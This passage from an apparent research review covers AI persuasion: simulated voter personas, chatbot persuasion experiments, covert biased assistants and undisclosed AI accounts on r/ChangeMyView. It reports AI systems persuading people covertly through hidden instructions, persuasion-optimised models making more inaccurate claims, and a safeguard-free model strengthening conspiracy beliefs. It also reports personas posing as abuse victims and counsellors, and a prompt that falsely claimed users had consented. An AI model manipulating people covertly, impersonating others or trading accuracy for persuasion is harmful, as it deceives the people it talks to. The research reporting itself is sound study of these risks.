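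Li and Ji then compared several prompts on people who had seen no intervention, as a careful supplier would, to find the one that gave the most realistic answers. The prompt that did best showed the model how similar people had answered. But it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, and for Claude 3 Haiku the error in the effect on behaviour rose from 8 points to 44. Another prompt, which told the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation, made the estimates more accurate in eight of the nine combinations, but its answers were not consistently more realistic.

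The three models were small and are now old, so current ones may make smaller errors. The result still matters for interpreting claims of progress. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions for studies it had not seen were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than before the training. This is a large gain in realism, and the model's estimates of effects may well have improved too, but the 36% figure does not measure that improvement.

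Correcting the sizes of predicted effects also takes more than halving every estimate. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* examined tests in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product. The model's raw predictions recovered only 39% of the real treatment effect, so halving them, as the survey experiments suggested, would have left about a fifth of the true figure. A correction therefore has to come from human data on a similar task. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar view after simulating three foreign-policy experiments published by other researchers in 2022. The simulated participants responded in the same direction as the human ones each time but could misjudge the size of the effect, and the paper recommends using them to find treatments worth testing on people.

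Personas are weak at simulating behaviour. Among the people in the climate experiment, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with taking environmental action. Among the personas run on GPT-4o mini the correlation was 0.39, and the prompt that had improved the simulated effects raised it to 0.75. The interventions that most changed people's beliefs were not the ones that most changed what they did, but under that prompt the simulated changes in belief and behaviour almost always went together. When Li and Ji rewrote three interventions to argue the opposite, the simulated attitudes generally followed, but the simulated behaviour showed no consistent pattern. A campaign that used such personas might find a message that wins agreement and wrongly expect it to raise turnout or donations.

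Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report a more favourable figure for behaviour in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. Their system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. However, they took the experiments from well-known economics papers, so the model may have trained on many of the results. It also had more difficulty with experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects in politics.

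Campaigns that want a different message for each kind of voter need to predict interactions, which are effects that depend on another factor, as when a slogan persuades renters but annoys homeowners. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*. So personas may be better at finding one good message for everybody than at tailoring messages to different groups.

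Because personas follow party lines too closely, a simulated audience may also contain too few persuadable voters. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in personas' opinions as in people's. The most extreme result came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and most capable model they tried. Its simulated partisans varied less than half as much within each party as real ones. Giving each persona a few lasting disagreements with its party made the pattern of opinions more realistic, but only partly improved predictions of how people respond when a question frames an issue differently.

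### Simulated focus groups

In a focus group, people also influence one another. A party brings together six to ten voters for an hour or two and listens to how they argue about a subject. The method has well-known faults: one loud participant can dominate, and people free in the afternoon are disproportionately retired, studying or short of work. A simulated group is ready within hours, and the party can rerun it with a different moderator or without the loud participant.

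Simulated groups may agree too readily, though. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested simple digital twins of 341 people from a study of how beliefs change. Each twin was given its human's demographics and personality scores. In the original study, each person rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw how others rated it, and could then revise their rating. The twins went through the same steps on 12 models. Overall, they changed their ratings more than the humans did, and a twin's change did little to predict its own human's change.

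The researchers also measured conformity, as the correlation between how far a participant's view was from the average of the others and how far it then moved towards that average. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. Eleven of the 12 models scored higher, eight by more than chance would explain. These were open models with short profiles, and a twin with a more detailed profile on a better model might conform less. But if a party saw these twins come to support a slogan, the change would mostly reflect the models' tendency to agree. That tendency might also help explain why GPT-4 overestimated the effects of messages, although nobody has shown that it does.

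Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, set out when a party should use simulated groups anyway. Their rule against using them to learn how voters make sense of politics applies however little is at stake, because the value of a live group lies in reactions that nobody planned. For comparing messages or strategies, the conditions depend on the damage a wrong answer could do:

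| What depends on the result | Example | What Novelli and colleagues require |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Making a rough shortlist of slogans | Personas are enough, even without data on real voters |
| A limited, reversible decision | Drafting answers to common questions | Personas built on voter data, ideally checked against people |
| A costly or far-reaching decision | Paid advertising or targeting | Personas checked against people, and used only to decide what to test next; live human evidence before anything goes out |

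In one example, a party has three messages for swing voters. Personas built on survey data rank the messages and raise a doubt about whether the favourite is credible. The party then runs three live groups before investing further, a stricter check than the table's standard for a reversible decision.

Novelli's group also worries that a faction within the party could commission simulation after simulation until one supports its position. Cummins's 252 versions of a single study suggest that this wouldn't take long. Another worry is that if strategists under pressure always choose the method that takes hours over the one that takes weeks, the party's staff will gradually lose the skill of judging an audience's mood, which they can't recover in the middle of a crisis.

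The rules are a proposal based on known faults, and no experiment has compared campaigns that follow them with campaigns that don't. Their reliance on data about real voters fits the evidence least well, because Li and Ji found that bringing a simulation's answers closer to people's could make its estimates of effects worse. Checking personas against real people helps with choosing messages only if the check includes how people respond to messages.

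There is little public evidence of how campaigns used simulated voters in 2026. The New Statesman (2026) reported in May that campaigns were already using them to shape their plans, and discussed Aaru, the startup that had forecast a Harris victory in 2024. In August, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she wouldn't be surprised if a couple of the key Senate campaigns experimented with them, and that she expected them to be the next big tool in the 2028 presidential race. On election day, Allen Porter made the trade's own case for caution in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026). He describes a manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The answer arrives in minutes, and Porter thinks it is dangerous because it sounds reasonable enough to mislead people.

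Stromer-Galley worries more about the public than about the campaigns. Politicians help decide which issues people talk about. If they get their idea of public opinion from a simulation and repeat it in speeches, voters may come to believe that others hold those views. She concedes that human focus groups never represented the public well either, because they left out the poor and the rich and included too many middle-class, educated people.

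### Screening harmful messages

The calculation that finds the best vaccination leaflet can also find the most effective argument against vaccination. Ashokkumar's group raised this risk and tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley concludes from the test that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set.

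A model's ability to rank messages may matter more to a propagandist than its ability to write them. Misleading messages are plentiful, but it is hard to know which ones work. Testing them on people costs money and leaves traces, because a survey company sees the questions, participants may complain, and a university would require an ethics review. Someone who tests them on personas avoids this scrutiny, and if they run an open-weight model on their own computer, no AI company sees the messages either. Exaggerated effect sizes would matter little to them, because they also need to know only which messages work better than others.

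This also takes little skill. The researchers run a public web page, Stanford's *Experimental Results Forecaster*, that predicts the effects of experiments on American adults. It uses GPT-4o mini to save money. The page is useful for a legitimate user with a few drafts and no budget.

Bickley argues for safeguards against using models to rank, optimise or target harmful persuasion, in addition to blocks on obviously harmful requests. These safeguards would have to distinguish between users who send the same text for opposite reasons. For example, a health agency might reasonably ask which of 50 false claims about a vaccine would deter the most people from getting it, so that it can rebut that claim first.

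## Survey experiments on persuasion and tailoring

Testing messages on simulated people shows at best which one is likely to work. To measure how much a language model can change people's minds, researchers have to let it talk to real people, and most use an online survey with the same basic design. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rate the statement again. A control group chats with a model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

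The control group matters because people's answers change even without persuasion. Someone who rates a belief at 95 may well rate it at 90 a few minutes later, and people selected for their strong views will on average give milder answers the second time. Researchers therefore assign people to the two groups at random and measure the effect as the difference between the groups' final averages.

In most of these experiments the model speaks as a chatbot instead of playing an invented person, so it resembles a campaign assistant that is openly an AI more than a covert persona. Hiding that the speaker is an AI may make little difference, though. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which conversations with a model weakened false beliefs whether or not participants thought they were talking to a human.

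### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

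Talking to GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word argument it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which written messages also shifted opinion, even on divisive policies such as a ban on assault weapons.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg's group estimated that training with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

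The researchers also trained models to persuade. Their most successful method resembles a simulated audience inside the conversation. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's view would shift, given the conversation so far. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training for persuasion produced gains of up to 51%, although the leading companies' models gained much less, about 0.6 points on average. Training models to imitate successful conversations did not make them reliably more persuasive.

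Telling a model to "Be as persuasive as you can" produced an effect of 8.3 points. Telling it to present plenty of facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, a gain of 27%. Some techniques that political psychologists recommend did worse than that first instruction. One was deep canvassing, in which the canvasser listens at length and the two sides share personal experiences.

### Voters, advertisements and champion debaters

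Votes are harder to change than views on policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises a test of this that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the change lasted a month. Science in Poland, a news service, reports a shift of up to 3.9 points, about four times the effect of advertisements in earlier elections.

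The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the samples were about 1,500 and 2,100 people, according to Scientific American. They were larger still, in double figures, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This order makes sense if chatbots have the most influence on subjects people know little about, since most Americans already knew a lot about Donald Trump by late 2024.

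Lin's group took its figures for advertisements from older studies with other participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots and advertisements in one experiment. They tested seven models on 19,145 people in two rounds and measured the share of people who supported a policy, not their average rating. The first round included a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. A technical fault left the minimum wage video blank, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the samples. They put it at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Anthropic's Claude models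 were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok the least.

A video of under a minute won over more than one person in eight, which is surprising because Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point. People's views on college fees are less settled than their choice of president, but people in a survey also watch to the end and give their opinion minutes later. The design probably inflates the effects of both the video and the chatbot, so the ratio between them is more informative than either figure. But the ratio also partly reflects the difference in length, because a typical chatbot wrote 614 words in its conversation, far more than anyone can say in a minute.

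Chatbots were also more persuasive than skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Human persuaders and AI models argued for the same British policies in typed conversations. The humans included winners of a four-round persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

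| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Lead of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters studied their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. None of the 275 individual persuaders in these comparisons reliably beat the AI.

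The AI's lead came from speed and volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and a human writing speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. A covert persona that has to post short replies at a believable pace would lose this advantage, but its operator could still run thousands of such personas, each about as persuasive as a champion debater.

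### More facts, more errors

In the *Science* study, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg's group used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

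The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. Such a chatbot would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

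The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests another explanation, that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and fall back on worse material. In that case a campaign could spread falsehoods unintentionally by choosing whichever chatbot persuades best. Vargiu and Nai also report that in Lin's experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country, despite instructions to stick to facts.

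Researchers disagree about whether asking for more facts helps at all. Chen, Kalla and Le copied the fact-heavy instruction from Hackenburg's group and found no overall benefit. In their second round, the increase in the share of people taking the chatbot's side was:

| Model | Plain instruction | Fact-heavy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
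| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These averages cover only two issues and are imprecise, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The loss for GPT is less likely to be due to chance, because GPT-4.1 also showed a loss in the larger first round (17.1 points against 12.7).

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. They tested newer models, and Lin's group had measured the value of facts in the opposite way, by forbidding the chatbot to use them. In Canada, that ban more than halved the chatbot's persuasive effect, according to Science in Poland. Chen's group points out that banning facts may also make a model worse in other ways. The two results can both be true, because most models already use facts when told simply to persuade. Removing those facts makes them less persuasive, while asking for more may displace something else that works.

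For GPT-5, that could be urging people to act, for example by calling their representative. The model did this unusually often under the plain instruction, and across all the conversations Chen's group rated, calls to action were associated with the largest changes of opinion. Citing sources and numbers made no difference. But a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person has already started to agree, so the association does not show that the suggestion persuaded anyone.

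### From opinions to actions

Survey participants can change a rating without committing to anything, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised donations to the organisation, but only by 8 pence per person.

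The chatbots that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Among eight strategies in the second experiment, giving facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Across conditions, the correlation between the effects on opinion and signing was 0.05 in the first experiment, which had only 15 conditions, and 0.18 in the second, which had only eight. With eight conditions, even a true correlation of 0.5 would usually go undetected, so the result for facts is better evidence that the two outcomes differ.

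Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign that wants to raise turnout among its own supporters could therefore learn little from most persuasion experiments, which measure only opinions. Simulated audiences would be no better a guide, because Li and Ji found that belief and behaviour are closely linked in personas.

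### Does tailoring help?

Public worry about AI persuasion is mostly about messages that exploit personal data. The main dispute in this research is whether such tailoring makes a model more persuasive.

Two well-known studies found that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. In four experiments with 1,788 people, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT tailor messages about exercise, the environment and charity to the recipients' preferences. The tailored messages had more influence than untailored ones, according to Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, its odds of being the more persuasive side were 81% higher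 than those of a human without such information. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of being more persuasive to 64%.

By contrast, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) and the *Science* study found little or no benefit from tailoring. The *Science* study tried three methods. The simplest added the participant's first rating, and their explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The other two trained models on this information and nine facts such as age, gender and party. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

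Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared the tailored message with. Suppose a tailored message moves opinion by 8.5 points:

| Compared with | Effect of the alternative | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| A dull generic message | 5 points | 3.5 points |
| The best generic message | 8 | 0.5 |
| A human opponent without data | 4.5 | 4 |

These figures are invented, but the comparisons are real. Salvi's 81% belongs in the bottom row because it compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it. It therefore includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without the data, which the debating experiments suggest is large. The middle row is closest to a campaign's decision, since a campaign that can use a model to write tailored messages can also use it to write a good general one. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the negative results in the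 same terms, as large studies that found little added value over strong generic prompts.

An effect as small as 0.43 points is also very hard to detect. If ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, the effect is 0.017 SD, and the sample-size formula for planning experiments gives about 54,000 people per group. Adjusting for people's first ratings reduces this to about 19,000 per group if those ratings correlate at 0.8 with the later ones. Only the *Science* study comes near that size. A study of 900 people can detect a gain from tailoring only if the gain is many times larger or chance exaggerates it.

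The second source of disagreement is the data. Age and party reveal little about why somebody opposes a carbon tax. The person's own reasons are far more informative, but the model doesn't need them in advance because people type them during the conversation. Even the "untailored" chatbots in the *Science* study responded to each participant's own arguments, so the 0.43 points are the additional effect of supplying personal data. This might also explain part of the advantage of conversations over 200-word texts, which could not respond to anyone, though the conversations were also longer.

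Physiological data might make chatbots more persuasive. Wei's group fitted 24 people with virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size, and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against their opinions. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the session. They moved towards the chatbot's side in 53% of the conversations in which it received these signals, compared with 26% of the others. But the chatbots that received the signals also had instructions to infer the person's mood and choose a suitable tone. With so few people and two changes made at once, the result justifies a larger experiment but is not yet much evidence that the signals themselves made the chatbot more persuasive.

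Tailoring a message does not guarantee that it will persuade. Dalmiere's group gave 835 people texts on ten issues, from the future of the penny to a ban on fossil fuels. GPT-4's texts, tailored to each reader's profile, changed opinions no more than neutral ones did. Training a small open model on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Every model's texts were tailored, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of tailoring.

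A campaign might still tailor its messages, because a model can do it at almost no cost and the 0.43-point gain is about 5% of the average effect. But the campaign would need a database of personal information and would run some risk of getting people wrong. These experiments also assigned each person an issue, whereas campaigns use data mainly to decide whom to contact and what to talk about. Personal data could be more useful for those decisions, even if they hardly improve the argument itself.

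### Correcting false beliefs and raising money

The same methods can serve purposes that most people would approve of. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. The model received this explanation and the person's rating of the belief, then argued against the evidence the person had given. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. The effects were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, several times the usual size in political persuasion.

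It is reasonable to expect a larger effect here because conspiracy theories contain checkable claims, and the evidence is usually on one side. Also, few people have ever argued with someone who knew the details of their particular theory, but a language model can often address those details.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested which features of the conversation made it persuasive. In two experiments with 2,193 believers, they changed one feature at a time. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. They also told the model to inform instead of persuade, or halved the length of its replies. None of these changes made much difference, and neither did replacing the conversation with a single message that answered the person's stated reasons. The effect shrank substantially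 only when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

This supports the idea that answering a person's reasons matters more than knowing their age or party, and it fits Lin's result in Canada. It also suggests that well-prepared humans could do the same with the facts available.

The method has also worked on harder cases. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that it substantially reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories among 1,224 Americans who held them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that it also worked on theories about the July 2024 shooting of Donald Trump, about a week after the event. But its success depends partly on trust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who thought ChatGPT was politically biased were harder to talk out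 of misconceptions about economics.

Chatbot conversations can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes three experiments in which 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. With its safeguards removed, the model was as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it, and the ordinary version strengthened it almost as much. Participants liked the chatbot more when it promoted the conspiracy. Because participants started out unsure, the result does not mean that a model could convert a committed sceptic as easily. A second conversation reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to strengthen belief in the first place.

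Charities could use persuasive models too. In two experiments, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg's *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) showed about 1,300 Americans short posts asking for donations to cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and others by people. Each participant could divide a 10-cent bonus among six charities and themselves. The AI's posts raised slightly more money. Tailoring posts to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity helped in one experiment. In the other, posts tailored to the wrong sort of person raised less, so charities that rely on outdated records could lose donations.

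The human writers were students, researchers and members of the public, so the experiment doesn't show that a charity should replace its fundraisers. The last experiment in the contest between humans and AI set AI against professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who were asking for donations to Save the Children. The AI raised more than three times as much, but these canvassers normally talk to people, and here they had to type.

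Even a good cause does not settle whether the method is acceptable. A charity that picks whichever chatbot raises the most money faces the same pressure towards inaccurate claims as a party does, and a donor who gave because of a false statistic has a fair complaint. The conspiracy experiments look better on this point, because there the accurate version works. (Whether warnings or a lesson in AI literacy help people resist, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports, is a matter for the discussion of safeguards.)

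### People who are paid to listen

Participants in all these experiments were paid. They had set aside the time and agreed to read and type, and nothing else on the screen competed for their attention. A voter who receives a message from a campaign's chatbot can ignore it. Hackenburg's group names this as the main limit on its results in both the *Science* study and the petition experiments. Participants stayed for seven exchanges when two would have earned the fee, which shows that they found the conversation tolerable once it began, not that they would have started one.

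Participants may also be unusually willing to go along with the exercise. In Lin's experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The effects that remained a month later, only about a third as large as the immediate ones, are less open to this doubt because few people would still remember exactly what they had answered.

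Participants in these surveys also hear from only one side. In an election, both parties can run chatbots, and a voter who talks to one may also talk to the other, or to a spouse. If the two chatbots are equally persuasive, much of their influence could cancel out. A side with better models, or with voters more willing to chat, would keep an advantage.

Whether a chatbot wins more supporters than a campaign video depends heavily on how many people are willing to talk to it. In the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, showing the video to 100 people won 13.5 extra supporters for the immigration policy. At 20.3 supporters per 100 conversations, a chatbot would need about 67 conversations to match that. If only two in every 100 people invited agreed to talk, a chatbot as persuasive as the one in the survey would win about 0.4 supporters per 100 invitations.

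## Field experiments: persuasion among people going about their own business

To change somebody's mind, a message has to reach them and then convince them. Political scientists call these two steps receiving and accepting a message, a distinction they take from John Zaller's 1992 book on public opinion. If a message has no effect on people it never reaches, its average effect on a population is

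$$\text{effect} = \text{share who receive it} \times \text{average effect on those who receive it}$$

In survey experiments, nearly everyone sees the message, so the experiments mostly measure whether people accept it. Outside a survey, few people may see a message, and few of those who do may accept it. People who follow politics closely see the most political messages and are usually the hardest to persuade.

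### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both steps with a chatbot they had built themselves. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. For four weeks these people got used to the chatbot by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. Those who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. In August 2026 the researchers assigned 3,160 active users at random to three groups for the next eight weeks:

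- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone, without conditions.
- 632 people kept the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

The hidden instruction applied only when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. The chatbot could then add one or two sentences for or against universal basic income, at most once per conversation. Someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might get useful advice followed by a remark that a basic income would help.

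Velez's group chose universal basic income to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, it fits naturally into conversations about work and money, and AI companies have a plausible interest in promoting it.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
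| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden campaign. The hidden campaign's effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.069 SD, and none of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected it.

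### Why the hidden effect was so small

Most people seldom saw the argument. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to see it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics about money to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end of the study. Even so, the chatbot mentioned UBI in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

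Some of those mentions were too hedged to count as an argument. Among people who completed the final survey, the share who had met at least one argument for the side assigned to them was 51 percentage points higher in the hidden-persuasion group than in the other groups. If the instruction did nothing to people who never met an argument, the effect on those who did was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07\ \text{SD}$$

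This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If the hidden campaign had been weaker only because some people never received the argument, it would have moved the group by about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. Missed exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the remaining factor of five comes from the weaker effect on people who did receive the argument.

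The effect was probably weak partly because a passing remark to someone who wants help with a tax form has little room for argument. In a separate test with 1,000 people, open conversations with the same two models did persuade people, shifting views on UBI by 0.56 SD for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD for Claude Sonnet 5.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers asked for people's opinions immediately after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a hidden argument. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect of the hidden argument was 0.099 SD, or about 0.14 after a similar division. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't assign people to have such conversations. But an earlier pilot on the same platform, in which the chatbot praised social media to people paid to discuss it,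 also suggests that the effect fades. It was 0.17 SD at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 by the final survey, about nine weeks after the pilot ended.

The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the final one, but they cancelled it because the hidden arguments had such a small effect, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted. In the *Science* study by Hackenburg's group, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The same rate here would leave 0.14 SD, which is twice the effect of receiving a hidden argument, whereas 0.36 SD is five times that effect.

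Encountering the argument more often did not seem to make it more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. But the estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out an increase about as large as the hidden effect.

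### Did people notice?

People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). But they trusted it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages.

Velez's group concludes that a company could not easily persuade its users both effectively and secretly. To have a larger effect, its chatbot would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the bias easier to notice. The open conversation seemed far more biased (by 1.28 SD) than a neutral chat. This argument is convincing for a company that has many competitors and cares about its reputation, but less so for a government that controls which chatbots its citizens can use, or for an operator who needs only a few weeks of influence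 before an election.

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The issue was obscure, the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and the new home page encouraged talk about the economy. Opportunities to persuade people would probably be rarer in an election, since only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterms.

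Other features made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to persuade. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month before the persuasion began, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers concede that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

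The experiment is also limited because participants knew they were talking to an AI assistant. An assistant has to wait for its user to bring up a suitable subject, but the operator of a covert persona can search for people who are already arguing about it. The persona can also claim to have lived through the thing under discussion, though readers can scroll past its comments. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a company that secretly biases its own chatbot, but weak evidence about fake people on social media.

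### Undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView

In the best-known test of covert personas, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, from November 2024 to March 2025. Neither Reddit nor its users knew about the test. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind, even partly, awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

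The researchers described their method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they later withdrew. They assigned each suitable post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, they gave the models only the post. For a personalised reply, they added another model's guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For a "community aligned" reply, they used a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts each time, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The account then waited, usually about 15 minutes, before posting it. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

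That check let through comments from accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the forum's moderators in the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025). One comment gave a detailed first-person account of being abused at 15. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the profiling also relied on a prompt in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, and said it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

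The draft reports these results:

| Kind of comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human | 3% | 2–3% |

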